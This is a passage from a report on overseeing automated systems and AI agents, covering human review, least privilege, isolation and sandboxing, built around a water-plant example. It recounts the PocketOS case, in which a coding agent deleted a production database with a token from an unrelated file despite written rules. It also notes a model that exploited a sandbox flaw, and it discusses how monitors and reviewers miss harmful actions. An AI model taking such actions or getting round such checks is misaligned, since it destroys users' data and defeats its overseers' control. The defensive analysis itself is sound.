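Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), accepts that overseers are fallible but draws a less drastic conclusion. Democracies surround officials with checks that limit the damage when they are incompetent or dishonest, and Laux would design human oversight the same way. Like Green, he wants an institution to answer for the reviewer's performance.

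Wang and colleagues defend human involvement more directly, although they write about AI agents, not government. They argue that a user's request rarely contains everything needed to judge an action, and that no model can supply a preference the user never stated. The hidden instructions that misled an agent may also mislead an automated reviewer. These are good reasons to ask users about their own files, but they carry less weight when an official reviews a decision about somebody else's benefits, because the official doesn't privately know what that person wants or needs.

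Another reply to Green is that people's performance can improve. Harmful approvals fell from 55% to 24% when Hossain and colleagues changed the screen, and the parole experiment, according to its title, found an improvement from explanations about fairness. But this reply supports Green's proposal as much as it weakens his premise. If the quality of oversight depends so heavily on design, a law that requires a reviewer should also require evidence of what the reviewer catches. The European guidelines on meaningful review call for authority and competence, but a reviewer with both can still miss an error.

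### Fewer prompts and better ones

The obvious way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, though many plan rejections may reflect preferences about how to do the work rather than safety concerns.

Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to improve review. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant. Seven of those 10 were excessive, so participants had fewer prompts and much more reason to be suspicious. They were still no better at stopping excessive actions than the group that reviewed all 18. But the session had only 18 actions, and fewer prompts might matter more after several hours.

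Zhong and colleagues propose replacing most prompts with a single review at the end. Their filesystem holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them and decided whether to keep them. On 112 routine tasks, this required fewer interactions with the user, and the agents still succeeded 99% of the time. The user also sees the changes to the files instead of a command that may be hard to read. The filesystem still prompts the user before sensitive access, because rejecting changes at the end can't undo an agent's having read a password.

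Automated reviewers can remove more prompts. In the test with paid testers, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed. If their errors had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have been expected to refuse about 16. The commands it missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too, and adding a human check after the automated one would have cut misses only from 116 to 110.

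The automated reviewer did worse on a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The human detection rate was only 13.6%, but an engineer who reviews two important changes a day may be far more careful than a tester responding to a fiftieth prompt.

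Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor behind their summary screen block harmful actions directly, and sending a person only the cases where it reports too little evidence to decide. Reviewers would then have few requests and a clear reason to examine each one. When the monitor blocked actions directly, the number of harmful actions carried out fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, out of 120 attempts each. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. The approach depends on the monitor having a full record of what the agent does. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record, the monitor caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%.

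### Planted tests and rotation

Planted test cases are a good way to measure how attentive reviewers are. A reviewer as inattentive as the average tester in Anthropic's study would fail the first planted test 86% of the time, so a manager would learn of the problem within days. It is less clear whether the tests also make reviewers more attentive. None of these experiments compared reviewers who expected planted cases with reviewers who did not.

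Regular tests might help operators catch more errors. One test a week would raise the number of harmful proposals that the water plant's operators see from 10 a year to 62, or from one in 876 to about one in 142, so errors would surprise them less. But the plant would then be measuring performance with the tests in place, and would have to keep running them for as long as it claimed any improvement. The tests also have to vary, or operators will learn to recognise the tests instead of bad doses.

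The evidence for rotating reviewers is weaker. Refusals of dangerous commands fell from about 17% to 5%, which suggests replacing a reviewer well before the fiftieth prompt. At the plain screen's median pace, that prompt would arrive after about 14 minutes. Constantly supplying fresh reviewers would be expensive, and at the early rate they would still miss about 83% of the dangerous commands. New reviewers also know less about what the agent has been doing, so they are less equipped to spot danger that comes from a combination of steps. Rotation may help people who start out vigilant. At the water plant, 50 proposals take more than two days to arrive, so ordinary shift changes already rotate the reviewers.

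### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer gives them an opinion to compare with it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Researchers call steps that make people think before accepting advice "cognitive forcing". Explanations have a more mixed record in the research the paper summarises. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

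At the water plant, the operator could enter a dose based on the sensor readings before seeing the software's proposal. If the operator entered 2.1 and the software proposed 2.6, the gate could hold the request and call a supervisor, even if the operator had not noticed anything wrong. The method fails if the operator and the software rely on the same faulty sensor, and an operator who has to enter a dose every hour may start copying the previous one. Asking for an estimate only for unusual doses and a random sample of the others would reduce that temptation.

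It is harder to apply to an AI agent, since a reviewer can't be expected to guess which command the agent will choose. But the reviewer can state in advance what must not happen, and the gate can display that statement next to the request, as the log and summary screens did. A remembered preference alone seems too weak. Before Yan's simulation began, participants said the assistant should never take some example actions. Their standing rules later triggered 56 prompts for such actions, and they approved 24.

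## Least privilege: limiting what the system is able to do

If a system's account has no right to delete a database, a command to delete it will fail even if a tired reviewer approves it. Least privilege therefore limits the harm from errors that neither the system nor the reviewer detects. It can't prevent errors in the task itself, because the system must keep the rights the task requires.

### Cutting access down

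Suppose the water plant first installed its dosing software under an engineer's account, which can reach almost everything in the control system. To reduce this access, the staff start by listing the actions the task needs: reading the chlorine and flow sensors, reading recent doses, and sending one proposal an hour to the approval gate. They should base the list on the task rather than on a log of what the software has done, because a log would include access the software never needed and might leave out rare but necessary actions, such as reading a backup sensor.

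An automated system needs its own identity. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article on access for AI agents, people commonly share their own passwords with agents. If dosing software uses an engineer's account, it has all the engineer's rights, and the logs can't show which of them changed a setting. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, and tying them to the person or system that operates it.

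The staff grant this new identity rights to named resources, such as two particular chlorine sensors, rather than to the whole control system. They also separate read access from write access, because reading a sensor can at worst reveal the reading, while writing to it could change its calibration and make a bad dose look normal to everybody. NIST's catalogue describes access rules that depend on the action (read, write or delete), the time of day and the location.

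Credentials should expire quickly. Many programs gain access by presenting a token, a string of characters that often works for whoever holds it. NIST warns that people leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the dosing software received a new five-minute token for each hourly proposal, a usable token would exist for only two hours a day. Some systems also make the sender prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. Neither measure stops an intruder who has taken over the software, because the intruder can wait for the next token.

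The enforcement point blocks everything the staff have not granted, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If the list of granted rights is incomplete, the enforcement point could block a sensor reading at 3 a.m. and the old dose would keep running, so the staff should test the list before the software goes live. After that, they compare the rights they granted with the rights the software uses. A right that it hasn't used for a year is probably unnecessary, unless it exists for emergencies.

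### The dosing software before and after

The table assumes that the pump accepts commands only from the approval gate once the staff have made the change.

| Resource | Right before | Worst action before | Right after | Worst action still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine pump | Set any dose | Poison customers without anyone's approval | Propose a dose to the gate | Propose a harmful dose that the operator approves |
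| Chlorine sensors | Read and recalibrate | Make a harmful dose look normal | Read | Reveal the readings |
| Alarm limits | Read and change | Silence the alarm | None | None |
| List of approvers | Read and change | Approve its own proposals | None | None |
| Dose records | Read, add and delete | Erase the evidence | Read | Reveal past doses |

The ten harmful proposals a year would still reach the operator, because the software's function is to propose doses. The plant therefore can't claim any extra risk reduction for those proposals in its calculation.

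The change makes the rest of the calculation believable. When the software ran under the engineer's account, one fault in it could send a bad dose, recalibrate the sensor and raise the alarm limit, so the plant couldn't count the operator and the alarm as independent safeguards. With the narrower rights, a fault in the software can't disable either safeguard. A broken sensor could still mislead both the software and the operator.

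### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The company's founder, Crane, described it within two days in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in staging, a test copy of the system, it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. According to Crane, one request took nine seconds to delete the production data and the backups stored on the same volume.

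PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, and Crane posted the news on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*).

The company and its provider disagree about why the token could do far more than its job required. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's rights, so every token was "effectively root", with full control. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which reproduces the same deletion command. He lists narrower tokens that work only in one workspace, project or environment, and explains that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious.

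The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A token confined to staging should have made that guess harmless, provided staging and production didn't share the volume. But a token for managing live domains has to work in production. Abdelwahab describes project tokens that work only in certain places, but he mentions no way to restrict one to managing domains. A token limited to production might therefore still have deleted the database. This case supports Crane's view that providers should let customers limit tokens by operation as well as by environment and resource.

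PocketOS had assigned the agent to staging, but the agent could read a file that held a more powerful credential. A list of an agent's rights therefore has to include every credential the agent can find. PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands. These failed, as Summer Yue's instruction about her emails did, because nothing outside the agent enforced them.

Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as they already did on its dashboard. This protects customers whose tokens still grant too much access, if they notice the deletion in time.

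### What NIST's controls require

Three controls in NIST's catalogue cover most of this work. AC-6 (least privilege) governs how much access each user or program should have, AC-3 (access enforcement) requires the system to enforce those limits, and CM-7 (least functionality) removes functions that nobody needs. The copy of AC-6 in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* applies to "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as to people, so it covers an AI agent as written. Under AC-6, organisations should also consider creating extra processes and accounts. For example, the water plant could run the program that reads sensors separately from the one that sends proposals.

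According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, an assessor determines whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. The last column below applies these three questions to the water plant.

| Control | What it requires | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3 | The system enforces approved access rights | Whether the pump refuses a command sent directly from the software's account |
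| AC-3(12) | Applications declare the access they need at installation, and someone approves later changes | Whether the software's present rights match its declaration |
| AC-6 | Users and processes have only the access their tasks need | Whether each right corresponds to a step in the task |
| AC-6(1) | Only authorised people or roles can reach security functions | Who can change the list of approvers |
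| AC-6(2) | Administrators use ordinary accounts for ordinary work | Which account the engineer uses to read email |
| AC-6(3) | Privileged commands run over a network only for compelling reasons | Whether the plant has recorded a reason for each one |
| AC-6(5) | Only specified people or roles hold privileged accounts | Whether the software runs under one |
| AC-6(7) | The organisation reviews rights periodically and removes those it can't justify | Whether staff removed the rights that the last review rejected |
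| AC-6(8) | Specified software can't run with more rights than the person using it | Whether a junior operator can use the software to change a restricted setting |
| AC-6(9) | The system logs the use of privileged functions | Whether a test change appears in the log |
| AC-6(10) | Ordinary users can't run privileged functions | Whether the system refuses when one tries |
| CM-7 | The system provides only essential functions, ports and services | Whether the dosing computer has a command line or remote login that it doesn't need |

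Of the two remaining enhancements, AC-6(4) calls for separate processing domains and AC-6(6) restricts privileged access by outsiders. Neither appears in NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, according to NIST Mapper. AC-6 itself appears only in the moderate and high sets, so a federal agency could run a low-impact system without it.

Many controls also leave blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-6(8) covers whatever software the organisation specifies, so a short list could satisfy it while protecting very little. FedRAMP's *Access Control* fills in these blanks for cloud services that US agencies use. It applies AC-6(8) to all software except programs that the provider explicitly documents.

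NIST has a related assessment guide for contractors who hold sensitive government information. myctrl.tools' *Least Privilege Assessment* reproduces one of its checks, on whether access to privileged accounts follows least privilege. Another check is whether the organisation has identified its security functions. A plant that had never listed those functions would fail the second check.

CM-7 covers routes that the access rules do not cover. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's chat mode, it needed their approval for every action that fell under a permission policy. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely. An organisation that had restricted chat mode would therefore have to disable agent mode.

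An assessor can confirm that every right serves a task, but a broad description of the task will justify broad rights. The task "propose a chlorine dose every hour" justifies very few rights, while "keep the company's software working", the kind of task people often give AI agents, could justify almost any.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that the controls NIST is preparing for AI agents are overlays, which are fully specified sets of controls and guidance tailored to a particular use. NIST published its plan in August 2025 and proposed five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

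Predictive AI is the furthest along. NIST released an annotated outline of that overlay in January 2026, ahead of a first public draft. In late October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page offered no outline for either of the agent overlays. (The project's new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal departments to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

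Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a separate project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. From February to April, they invited comments on questions including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need.

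The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still lists the draft project description as a later step, and the programme entry calls the demonstration "planned".

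NIST intends to produce a practice guide with working examples. The first version would cover agents inside an organisation, where staff control both the agent and the systems it uses, and would exclude agents from untrusted sources. NIST does not yet have a standard for how narrow an agent's rights should be.

### Permissions for a single task

The dosing software does the same job every hour, so the plant can set its permissions in advance. An agent that answers email in the morning and repairs code in the afternoon would need permissions for both jobs all day if they were fixed in advance. Some research tools try to avoid this by generating permissions for each task. They infer from the user's request which actions the agent needs and block others while it works.

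Five of the 21 designs that Michael and Roesner surveyed in 2026 predict permissions from context in this way. Another, MiniScope, uses integer linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices, to identify the smallest set of privileges required. These methods are appealing because users don't have to write rules or answer a prompt at every step.

If the prediction is wrong, the permissions will be wrong too. If a language model writes them and an attacker's text reaches that model, it may grant what the attacker wants. Michael and Roesner therefore distinguish designs that use a model during enforcement from those that enforce permissions with ordinary code or by asking the user. They put 12 of the 21 designs in the second group. Eleven defined permissions formally, which makes them easier to check, but none had a proof that its enforcement code was correct.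 No design combined little work for users, formal rules and predictable enforcement.

These results describe how the tools work, but Michael and Roesner did not measure how many harmful actions each one blocked, so engineers can't take a figure from their survey to use in a risk calculation. In Yan's experiment, people's standing rules worked when they forbade an action, but they forbade very little, which suggests that the difficulty lies in choosing what to forbid. A tool that generates permissions also has to make that choice, and if it forbids too much, the agent can't finish the task.

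### Harm within the rules

A system with well-chosen access rights can still cause harm. An agent that releases payments can release the wrong one, just as the dosing software can propose the wrong dose. The organisation can reduce the damage by limiting the size of each action, but it can't do so by narrowing access further unless it takes the job away from the agent.

Rights that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An agent that may read the payroll and send email to customers can send the payroll to a customer. Staff who review each right separately may miss this, and checking combinations quickly becomes impractical, since ten rights form 45 pairs but 100 form 4,950, and some leaks need three or more steps. Booth and colleagues warn that an agent may also combine data from several sources into something more sensitive than any of them, which the person who asked may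 have no right to see.

Rules about where information may go deal with this better than rules about who may read it. NIST gives the example of tagging a set of personal data so that nobody can combine it with certain other data. Several of the designs that Michael and Roesner surveyed label information as public or private and stop private information from reaching public tools. The payroll agent could then read salaries and write to customers, but not include salaries in what it writes to them. Such rules depend on correct labels, and in many of these systems users can label their own requests but not outside data or tools.

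A program can be tricked into using its permissions for somebody else, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. Michael and Roesner cite a June 2026 report by Krebs on Security that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. A safer bot would check the requester's permissions as well as its own. NIST describes emerging standards that pass the original user's authority along a chain of agents and narrow it at each step.

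That check doesn't help when a legitimate user asks the agent to read a document that contains a malicious instruction, because the user may well have the right to do everything the attacker wants. Limiting permissions to a single task offers more protection here, since an agent that only has to summarise a document doesn't need permission to send anything.

Rights also accumulate because people complain when a right is missing but not when one is unnecessary. Two of the designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed could make this worse, because they update permissions based on the user's past choices and provide no way to prevent or reverse the update. AC-6(7) requires periodic reviews because the need for a right may change over time.

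A review works only if somebody can say what each right is for. Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the technology services company Avanade, does not let an agent go live without a named person to contact if it breaks. He says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that the question of whom to contact often "has no real answer". An organisation can also make rights expire unless their owner renews them, so that forgotten access ends. The water plant would need a warning well before each expiry, because the dosing software can't work safely without its sensor readings.

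## Isolating the system while it runs

Narrow access rights keep software from using commands it shouldn't have, but a fault can disable a safeguard without using any command. Suppose the water plant runs its dosing software, approval gate and independent chlorine monitor on one computer. A memory error in the dosing software could overwrite the gate's maximum dose. If the dosing software got stuck in a loop and used all the processor's time, the monitor might read its sensor too late. Safety engineers use isolation to keep a fault in one component from corrupting another's data, depriving it of computing resources or delaying it.

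### Partitioning in aircraft and spacecraft

Aircraft designers traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot, its own computer. The functions shared so little that faults rarely spread between them. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) explains that separate computers were expensive, with as many as 50 processors on a large airliner, so designers began to put several functions on one computer. Faults can spread between functions that share a computer. By Rushby's account, the Phobos I spacecraft failed because a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

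Partitioning divides a shared computer so that each function runs as though it had its own. By Rushby's benchmark, a partitioned system should contain faults as well as an imaginary system in which every partition has its own processor, devices and communication lines. Software in one partition must not change another partition's code or private data, or command its devices. It also must not affect how quickly, how regularly or for how long another partition can use a shared resource.

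Designers usually protect memory with hardware that checks every access against a table of permitted addresses. Only the kernel, the program at the core of the operating system, can change the table. When one partition's turn on the processor ends, the kernel saves that partition's working values, loads the next partition's values and switches to its permissions. The kernel can also give each partition a fixed share of time. If the dosing software had 40 milliseconds in every 100, and the gate and monitor had 30 each, a stuck dosing program would waste only its own 40 milliseconds.

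A designer can instead add checks to the program so that it tests an address before using it. Rushby cites a slowdown of just 4% for this method. The checks can miss a memory error caused by radiation, but the added risk is small. Let p be the chance that radiation corrupts a given function directly, and q the chance that such an error in one function spreads to another. If the processor runs n other functions, an error that spreads from one of them has a 1/n chance of hitting the given function. That function's total risk is therefore p + n × pq/n, or p(1 + q).

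Partitioning also saves work. DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, has levels from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E. Without partitioning, a minor program on the autopilot's computer would need Level A work, because its faults could reach the autopilot. Rushby points out that this discourages designers from adding useful extras such as continuous self-tests. However, the partitioning software itself should meet at least the highest level of anything it separates, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024).

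Another aviation standard, ARINC 653, defines the services that a partitioned operating system offers to programs. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, points out that complying with the standard does not guarantee robust partitions. The supplier still has to prove that the partitions hold.

That proof is harder on modern processors, which have several cores that run programs at the same time. Programs on different cores can delay each other even if they exchange no data, because they share memory, a cache or the connections between cores. The FAA calls these "interference channels". For the more critical levels, it generally expects a manufacturer to identify each channel, verify the protection against it, and confirm that the processor can meet the programs' combined demands in the worst case. It considers tests on the real processor in its final configuration more likely to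 reveal errors than a simulation.

The FAA's guidance does not cover systems that move running programs between cores or run several streams of instructions at once on each core. Ordinary servers commonly do both, so engineers' confidence in aircraft partitions would not apply to a plant's chlorine monitor running on such a server.

NASA's software assurance staff must analyse the design to ensure that it uses partitioning or isolation methods and logically separates safety-critical components and data from the rest. Under NASA's guidance, the safety-critical parts should also survive memory faults and outside disturbances. At the water plant, staff could supplement this analysis with a test in which they deliberately overload the dosing software and time the monitor's response.

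### Freedom from interference in cars

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, calls the same goal "freedom from interference". Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes its definition as the absence of cascading failures between components that could violate a safety requirement. A failure cascades when it makes another component fail. (The 2018 edition of the vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is due for revision.)

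The standard gives each piece of safety-related software an integrity rating. If software with different ratings runs together, developers must either build all of it to the highest rating or protect the higher-rated parts from the lower-rated ones, according to AUTOSAR (2023), an overview from the partnership that writes common software specifications for cars. They must consider faults in memory, timing, execution and the exchange of information.

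When a program attempts a forbidden memory access, the hardware blocks it and AUTOSAR's operating system can shut down or restart the partition. Timing needs separate checks. One measures how long a program takes between two points in its code, but it runs only when the program reaches the second point, so it misses a program that never gets there. Another tracks a regular signal from the program and detects when it comes too rarely or too often. The water plant would want the second kind for its chlorine monitor, because a monitor that has stopped is the greater danger.

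AUTOSAR describes several limits of memory partitioning. Restarting a partition interrupts every healthy program in it, and switching between partitions takes processing time. The operating system doesn't confine programs the designer has marked as trusted. On some chips, the memory protection covers only one core, so other cores and devices can still reach the same memory.

AUTOSAR notes that ISO 26262 does not require separation between components with the same rating. But Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* points out that such components can still interfere with each other, and that a higher-rated component can disrupt a lower-rated one. Rushby recommends partitioning even when every program meets the same level, because it is much harder to show that a program has no unintended effects than that it does its job. Rushby's advice seems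 safer for the water plant, because building the gate and the monitor equally carefully would not stop one from disabling the other.

### Separating control from safety in process plants

In a chemical plant, the ordinary control system keeps the process running, and a safety system intervenes when the process becomes dangerous. *Functional safety*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes that companies normally design ordinary control systems to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents, and that failures of these systems can often lead to accidents. A safety system that depends on the control system may therefore fail just when it has to intervene.

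IEC 61508 allows a plant to treat its control system as outside the safety system on four conditions. IEC's summary, which Omron's *Do control systems that place demands on a safety related system* reproduces, requires the plant to:

- assume that the control system fails dangerously more than once in 100,000 hours
- demonstrate that it achieves whatever failure rate the plant has assumed
- identify its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures
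- keep it separate from and independent of every safety system.

Once in 100,000 hours is about once in 11 years. The water plant's dosing software makes ten harmful proposals a year, about 114 times as often. The plant therefore has to treat the software as a source of danger and rely on something else for protection.

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes IEC 61508 as the standard for manufacturers and IEC 61511 as the standard for plant owners and the engineering companies that design their systems. Under IEC 61511, if the control system does not meet the standard, the safety system must be independent enough of it to remain reliable. The two systems also must not share a device whose failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. At the water plant, a chlorine sensor shared by the dosing software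 and the monitor would be such a device.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four ways to arrange the two systems. The last column gives examples of faults that could affect both.

| Design | What control and safety share | What could affect both |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No controllers, networks or engineering tools | A fire or a power cut |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | Wrong data sent over the link |
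| Integrated | A network and sometimes an engineer's workstation | An intruder, or a mistake at the workstation |
| Common | The controller, sometimes with separate processors inside | A failure of the controller |

Integrated designs were becoming more common in 2017, but common controllers were still rare. Suppliers can get all four certified, but a certificate for the equipment doesn't cover how a plant's staff use it. When one company supplies both systems, the same people may design, change and maintain them, and so make the same mistake in both. The 61508 Association recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate teams.

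Intruders are another reason for separation. Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026) argues that the assumption that control and safety won't fail together in a networked plant has been indefensible since the TRISIS incident, in which attackers targeted a safety system. Capula sells to such plants, so it has an interest in the argument, but the incident does show that an attacker may target the safeguard itself.

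### The overfilled vapour recovery unit

Fuel terminals use vapour recovery units to capture the petrol vapour that escapes when they fill tankers and ships. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a unit that overfilled with liquid petrol after its control system failed.

The failure held the unit's inlet and outlet valves open. Pressure from the storage tank pushed petrol through the unit and out of its air outlet stack. The overfill protection should have stopped the flow, but it depended on the control system that had just failed, as did the emergency shutdown and the overheating protection. Neither the supply line nor the return line had an independent valve that operators could close remotely. The spill could have caused a serious fire, an explosion and extensive environmental damage.

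The overfill protection and the emergency shutdown did not reduce the risk from an overfill that began with a control-system failure. An analyst who counted them as two layers, each reducing risk tenfold, would have credited the unit with a hundredfold reduction.

HSE told operators to find out which safety functions depend on the control system, and to compare the equipment with the drawings and risk assessments. It also quoted industry guidelines that suggest considering two valves in series on each petrol line. A second valve helps if the first one jams, but it would not have helped here if the same control system had held both open.

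Even a rare shared fault can account for most of the risk. Suppose one in 100 of the water plant's harmful doses came from a computer fault that also disabled the gate and the monitor. With ten harmful doses a year, that fault alone would harm customers about once in ten years, which is ten times the tolerable rate, even if the safeguards caught every other harmful dose. HSE's *Control systems* recommends using different technologies, independent utilities and physical separation to protect against such faults. The water plant could give its monitor a separate sensor and power supply, and build its cut-off from simple relays instead of software.

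### Containers, virtual machines and other limits

Most automated decision systems, including AI agents, run on ordinary computers, whose owners can limit how much memory and processor time each program uses and which files it may open. They can also put programs in a container, which has its own view of the files and network but shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine isolates programs further because it has its own operating system, including the kernel.

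Rushby explains that partitions on top of a full operating system rely on a great deal of software, and a fault in any of it might connect them. Isolation between virtual machines, by contrast, relies only on the hardware and the kernel beneath them, if the designer keeps that kernel small. ELISA's *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System* describes interference that can arise inside the Linux kernel, which every container on a Linux computer shares.

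Owners can also control what goes in and out of the sandbox. They can block network connections to unapproved addresses, make files read-only, and keep passwords and tokens outside. When a credential is kept outside, the program sends its request without it, and a service outside the sandbox adds it before passing the request on.

| Method | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
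| Process limits | Excessive use of memory and processor time, and access to forbidden files | Faults in the shared kernel | Legitimate work fails if the limits are too tight |
| Container | Programs reading or changing files outside the container | Faults in the shared kernel, and any folder the owner has shared | Work to build and update each container |
| Virtual machine | Most kernel faults spreading to other systems | Faults in the virtualisation software and shared hardware | More memory, and another operating system to maintain |
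| Blocked outbound network | Sending data to unapproved addresses | Misuse of approved addresses | Work to maintain the list and handle exceptions |
| Read-only files | Changing or deleting the files | Reading them and passing on their contents | A separate place for the program's output |
| Credentials kept outside | Copying the credential | Harmful requests that the outside service accepts | Another service to run and protect |

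Several of these methods could have prevented the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task. If the token had been outside the sandbox, the agent could not have found it. Blocking Railway's address would also have stopped the deletion request, but that would have been practical only if the agent's task didn't need Railway.

An organisation also has to decide which parts of an agent go inside the sandbox. A language model by itself only turns text into text, so there is little to confine. Octopus Deploy, which sells software deployment tools, reports that developers of agents for shared use commonly run the model outside the sandbox and confine the tools that carry out its commands. The approval gate and the logs can then stay outside too, where code that the agent writes cannot change them.

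### NVIDIA's controls for coding agents

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published the controls that its AI red team, a group that tests systems by attacking them, wants for agents that write and run code. The main threat in NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* is text in which an attacker has hidden instructions for the agent. NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory:

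- Block network connections except to approved places.
- Block the agent from writing files outside its working folder.
- Block all changes to the agent's configuration files, including those inside the working folder.

It recommends six more:

- Block the agent from reading files outside its working folder.
- Put the whole programming environment, with everything it starts, in the sandbox.
- Give the sandbox its own kernel, for example with a virtual machine.
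- Require fresh approval every time an action would break the isolation rules.
- Supply passwords and other secrets without exposing them to the agent.
- Manage the sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't build up in it.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. An application can inspect the agent's command before it runs, but it can't monitor or control any program that command starts. Limits in the operating system apply to every program in the sandbox.

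The agent may read and write in its working folder without asking for approval, except for configuration files, so users see fewer prompts. Users can approve some exceptions, but no approval should let the agent change its own configuration or reach files on the company's central blocklist. This is like the water plant's fixed maximum dose, which an operator cannot override even by mistake.

The list comes from the red team's experience, and NVIDIA doesn't measure how much harm each control prevents. The list also excludes harm from inaccurate output, so a sandbox that met every item could still let through a dangerous dose. NVIDIA only recommends a separate kernel, but an organisation whose agents run unfamiliar code next to production systems would be wise to require one, because a container shares its kernel with everything else on the computer.

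### Shared parts and deliberate openings

Isolated software has to communicate to be useful. Rushby encountered this problem when trying to define partitioning as perfect when no partition can affect the software in another. Aircraft functions supply each other with data, so the definition has to allow intended messages, even though they can be wrong, and exclude every other effect.

When a sandboxed system can reach a real tool, the tool's permissions determine how much harm the system can do through it. A payment agent in a flawless virtual machine could still send $1 million to the wrong account if the payment service accepted the request. Designers should therefore list every opening in the sandbox and work out the most harmful request that the tool on the other side would accept. The dosing software should have only one outward opening, for sending proposals to the approval gate.

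Octopus Deploy goes further and says that the term "sandbox" means little for agents shared across an organisation, because existing access policies can secure their tools. That is reasonable when each tool performs one narrow task. But if a tool runs whatever code the agent writes, that code still needs to be confined, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

Too many messages can be as harmful as a wrong one. Electronic Design describes "babbling", in which a faulty component sends messages at a high rate or keeps repeating them. If the dosing software sent the gate 1,000 proposals in an hour, the operator could miss an important one. A limit of one routine proposal an hour would protect the operator's attention much as a time slot protects another program's share of the processor. The gate would need a separate route for urgent changes, with its own limit.

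Designers also have to look for connections that are easy to overlook. PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as its live data, so one deletion erased both. Two virtual machines may share a power supply, a network switch or an administrator who can shut both down.

A sandbox can also have flaws. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw its Mythos 5.1 model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. The company rates the incident as low in severity.

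The water plant can avoid much of the difficulty by running the chlorine monitor on its own small controller. The monitor only compares a sensor reading with fixed limits, so it needs very little computing power. A second controller would probably cost less than proving that nothing on the dosing computer could stop the monitor from working.

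## Separating tests from live systems and releasing in stages

A sandbox contains faults in software that is already running, but each new version of the water plant's dosing software can bring new faults. Engineers try to find them in a test environment that cannot affect the plant, then release the new version in stages so that any fault they missed does limited damage. A simple oversight can defeat both precautions. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of live trading.

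### What must differ between test and production

Test software needs its own accounts. If it logs in with a production password, one wrong address can send a test command to a real pump. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments*, a standard for agencies in the US state of Georgia, requires different passwords and logon procedures for the two environments. It also bars developers from production or limits them to troubleshooting that the agency records and monitors.

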